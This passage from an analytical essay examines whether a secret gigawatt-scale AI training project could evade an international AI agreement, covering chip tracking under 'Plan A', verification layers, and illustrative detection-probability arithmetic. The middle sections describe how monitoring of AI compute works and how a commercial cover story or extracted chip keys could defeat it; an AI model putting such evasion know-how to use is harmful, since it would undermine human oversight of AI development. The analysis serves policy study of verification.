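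According to the summary *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), the system would track 98.5 percent of chips, at audited sites called "whitesites." The remaining 1.5 percent of the 2029 supply would be 3 million H100-equivalents, slightly more than the top of the group's range for diversion. Without such a system, analysts could trace 78 percent of the chips sold by the end of 2025 to a named company, though knowing a chip's owner is less informative than knowing its location. If auditors had tracked 98.5 percent of those chips, about 300,000 H100-equivalents would have remained untracked, far too few for the reference site.

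The estimate depends heavily on inspections and assumes that the United States carries out the plan competently. According to the critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, the plan would make nearly all AI computing physically accessible to government monitors. The 98.5 percent therefore applies to a case where both governments have accepted intrusive checks, and cannot be applied to a rival that must look from outside. The group's figure for diversion also leaves out any detection after the agreement begins, when a secret project would have to find a building and run its chips.

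The size of the building the project would need depends on its chips. At the likely power use of Google's 2028 chips, 500,000 H100-equivalents would need about 220 MW of IT power. With Huawei chips as efficient as those at Horinger, the same capacity would need just over 1 GW, as much as the reference site. Filled with 2028 chips, the reference site would hold up to 2.3 million H100-equivalents, or 1.15 percent of the scenario's world supply. That is near the top of the group's range, so even a well-run diversion would usually not fill the site.

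The scenario's secret project uses a plausible number of chips. Epoch AI's median estimate of the number smuggled into China by the end of 2025 is higher, although those chips went to many buyers.

The group's members had different intuitions about secret projects while writing, and they still consider their uncertainty substantial. One of them wrote that even today's methods would very likely find a project of 500,000 H100-equivalents, but that he was less sure of this than of the scenario's ending. By 2040 in the scenario, lie detectors and privacy-preserving AI monitoring have made everyone confident that no secret project exists.

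### Objections to the model

Some critics think the model gives chips too much weight. If researchers found a far more efficient way to train AI, a small hidden stock of chips could be enough. A commenter on the launch post pointed out that the American and Chinese governments could then both run secret projects without the other knowing. The group proposes slowing such research. Another commenter thought about 90 percent of algorithmic progress depends on large amounts of computing. Nobody has good evidence for that share, and the value of a hidden site depends on it.

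Others doubt that the agreement would happen or last. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that a scenario cannot test a policy if it assumes the political change the policy needs. He notes that the individual writers gave Plan A only a 3 to 15 percent chance. They also put the chance that the agreement would collapse or be seriously impaired within ten years at about 48 percent. The critique adds that China leads in many industries and may see no need for such an invasive deal. If these critics are right, the tracking figures are of very little use for judging whether a gigawatt project could be hidden in the next few years.

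Neither objection makes a large building easier to hide. They do mean that a rival should not count on chip audits to find it.

### What inspectors and spies could each do

Verification researchers are more optimistic when the other side cooperates. Scher and Thiergart think countries could probably verify many kinds of AI agreement even if they had to start very soon, provided that leaders were strongly committed and the monitored countries took some part. They warn that most of the technical methods still need years of research, but inspectors with access can often do without them. Inspectors could immediately visit known data centers, count the chips and install cameras.

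Chips could also report their own location. A chip would answer signals from servers around the world, and the time each answer took would limit how far the chip could be from that server. An owner who extracted the chip's secret key could fake the answers, so the method needs chips that resist tampering.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* combines such tools into six layers: security features in the chips, two kinds of monitoring device attached to them, whistleblower programs, staff interviews and national intelligence. It treats hidden data centers as a separate problem from false statements about known ones. It uses satellite images and public records only as supplements because they are less robust. The paper concludes that states could eventually use all six layers, but builders could probably get around the technical ones until researchers make substantial progress.

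| Method | Readiness | Without the builder's government |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors counting chips | Could start now | Not possible |
| Chips that report their location | Need better protection against tampering | Possible only if the maker builds it in and the owner cannot disable it |
| Devices attached to chips | Technical problems unsolved | Not possible |
| Whistleblower programs and interviews | Little preparation needed | Only through defectors and agents |
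| National intelligence | In use | Possible |
| Satellite images | In use | Possible |

Most of the methods in the table cannot be used on an undeclared site in an uncooperative country. For example, nobody can attach monitoring devices to chips that have not been found. The public literature rates the remaining methods as supplementary or of unclear effectiveness, though it contains little about what intelligence agencies achieve in secret. IFP recommended in 2026 that intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor AI computing unilaterally, which suggests that it considers the existing ones inadequate.

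Much of the apparent disagreement comes from people having different sites in mind. Epoch AI's claim that large data centers are hard to hide is about campuses of hundreds of megawatts, while Scher and Thiergart worry about clusters of a few thousand chips that train together. The two views are compatible, and the reference site is the kind of large campus Epoch AI describes. The real dispute is about whether such a site could be disguised. Outsiders can never fully refute a suspicion like Webster's about the construction site near Beijing, and the same difficulty would help a real cover story.

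### When every method fails together

Koopmanschap and Barten observe that combining independent methods raises the chance of detection. The gain can be large, but it depends on the methods being independent. The following numbers are invented to illustrate the arithmetic.

Suppose a rival has four ways to identify a secret site: satellite images, chip accounting, public and utility records, and human sources. Each has a 50 percent chance of success over the life of the project. If they are independent, the chance that all four fail is 0.5⁴, or about 6 percent, so the rival has about a 94 percent chance of finding the site.

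Now suppose there is a 30 percent chance that the builder has a cover story good enough to cut every method to 10 percent. The secret part of a commercial cloud campus could work this way, because the images, chip deliveries and power contracts would all look exactly as they should. In that case the chance that at least one method succeeds is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 34 percent. The overall chance is:

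0.7 × 94% + 0.3 × 34% ≈ 76%

The possibility of a good cover story raises the chance that the site stays secret from 6 to 24 percent, although each method works as well as before in most cases. Eight methods of the same kind would find the site more than 99 percent of the time if they were independent, but only 87 percent of the time with the possible cover. Four methods would do slightly better, at 88 percent, if the chance of a good cover fell from 30 to 10 percent. A rival might therefore gain more from one source that can see through a cover, such as an employee who knows who the customer is, than from several more that the cover would fool.

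Shared failures have happened. In Iraq, neither the purchasing records nor the images of the Tarmiya plant revealed the calutron program.

The same detection rates determine how much a rival can conclude from a search that finds nothing. If it initially put the chance of a secret site at 20 percent, an empty search would lower that to about 1.5 percent if the search had a 94 percent chance of finding such a site, but only to about 6 percent if it had a 76 percent chance. A cautious government might find 6 percent too high to ignore and might build its own site in response to one that doesn't exist.

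False alarms, by contrast, would make the project harder to detect. A system with many detection methods would flag more suspicious sites, and the calculation above leaves out the chance that the real site would be overlooked among them.

### Finding it in time

A 76 percent chance of detection over the project's whole life includes discoveries that come too late to matter. Once the builder has trained its model and copied it elsewhere, a rival that learns about the site has few options left.

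To see how much this matters, suppose that the invented chances above cover the four years from the start of land clearing, and that an undiscovered project has the same chance of being discovered each month. The stages follow Abilene's schedule.

| Months after land clearing | Stage | No good cover | Good cover | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | First buildings running | 60% | 13% | 46% |
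| 29 | Campus complete | 81% | 22% | 64% |
| 48 | End of the period | 94% | 34% | 76% |

On these assumptions, the rival has about a two-in-three chance of finding the site before it is complete, and a less than even chance of finding it before any part of it is running.

A rival also needs time to respond. One that wanted to match the project would need about 16 months to get its own first buildings running, if it could build as fast as the Abilene developers. To have them ready when the secret campus was complete, it would have to discover the site by month 13, and the chance of that is 40 percent. A rival planning sabotage could act on a later discovery, and so could a treaty partner if the builder had not already finished the forbidden training run.

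The chance of discovery probably varies from month to month. Construction is the easiest stage to observe from above, since the halls are open and thousands of workers are on site, so the true chance of early discovery may be higher than the table suggests. Intelligence services tend to learn a site's purpose after they find it. American officials had probably located the building at Al-Kibar at least a year before they could say that it was a reactor.

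The *AI 2040* group considers secret projects much more worrying if an agreement starts when AI systems are already greatly speeding up AI research. It would prefer an agreement to begin at least a year before AI can fully automate programming. According to *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A*, its plan assumes it will be about ten years before countries can build up computing capacity that nobody can track.

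Even a rival that learns of the project in time may hesitate to act. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* contrasts nuclear weapons, where radar can show both sides that missiles are in the air, with AI, where signs of a dangerous project would be more like the verdict of a panel of experts who often disagree. A large building with a gigawatt of cooling and no known customer would be ambiguous evidence of this kind, and a government would have to decide how much to risk on it.
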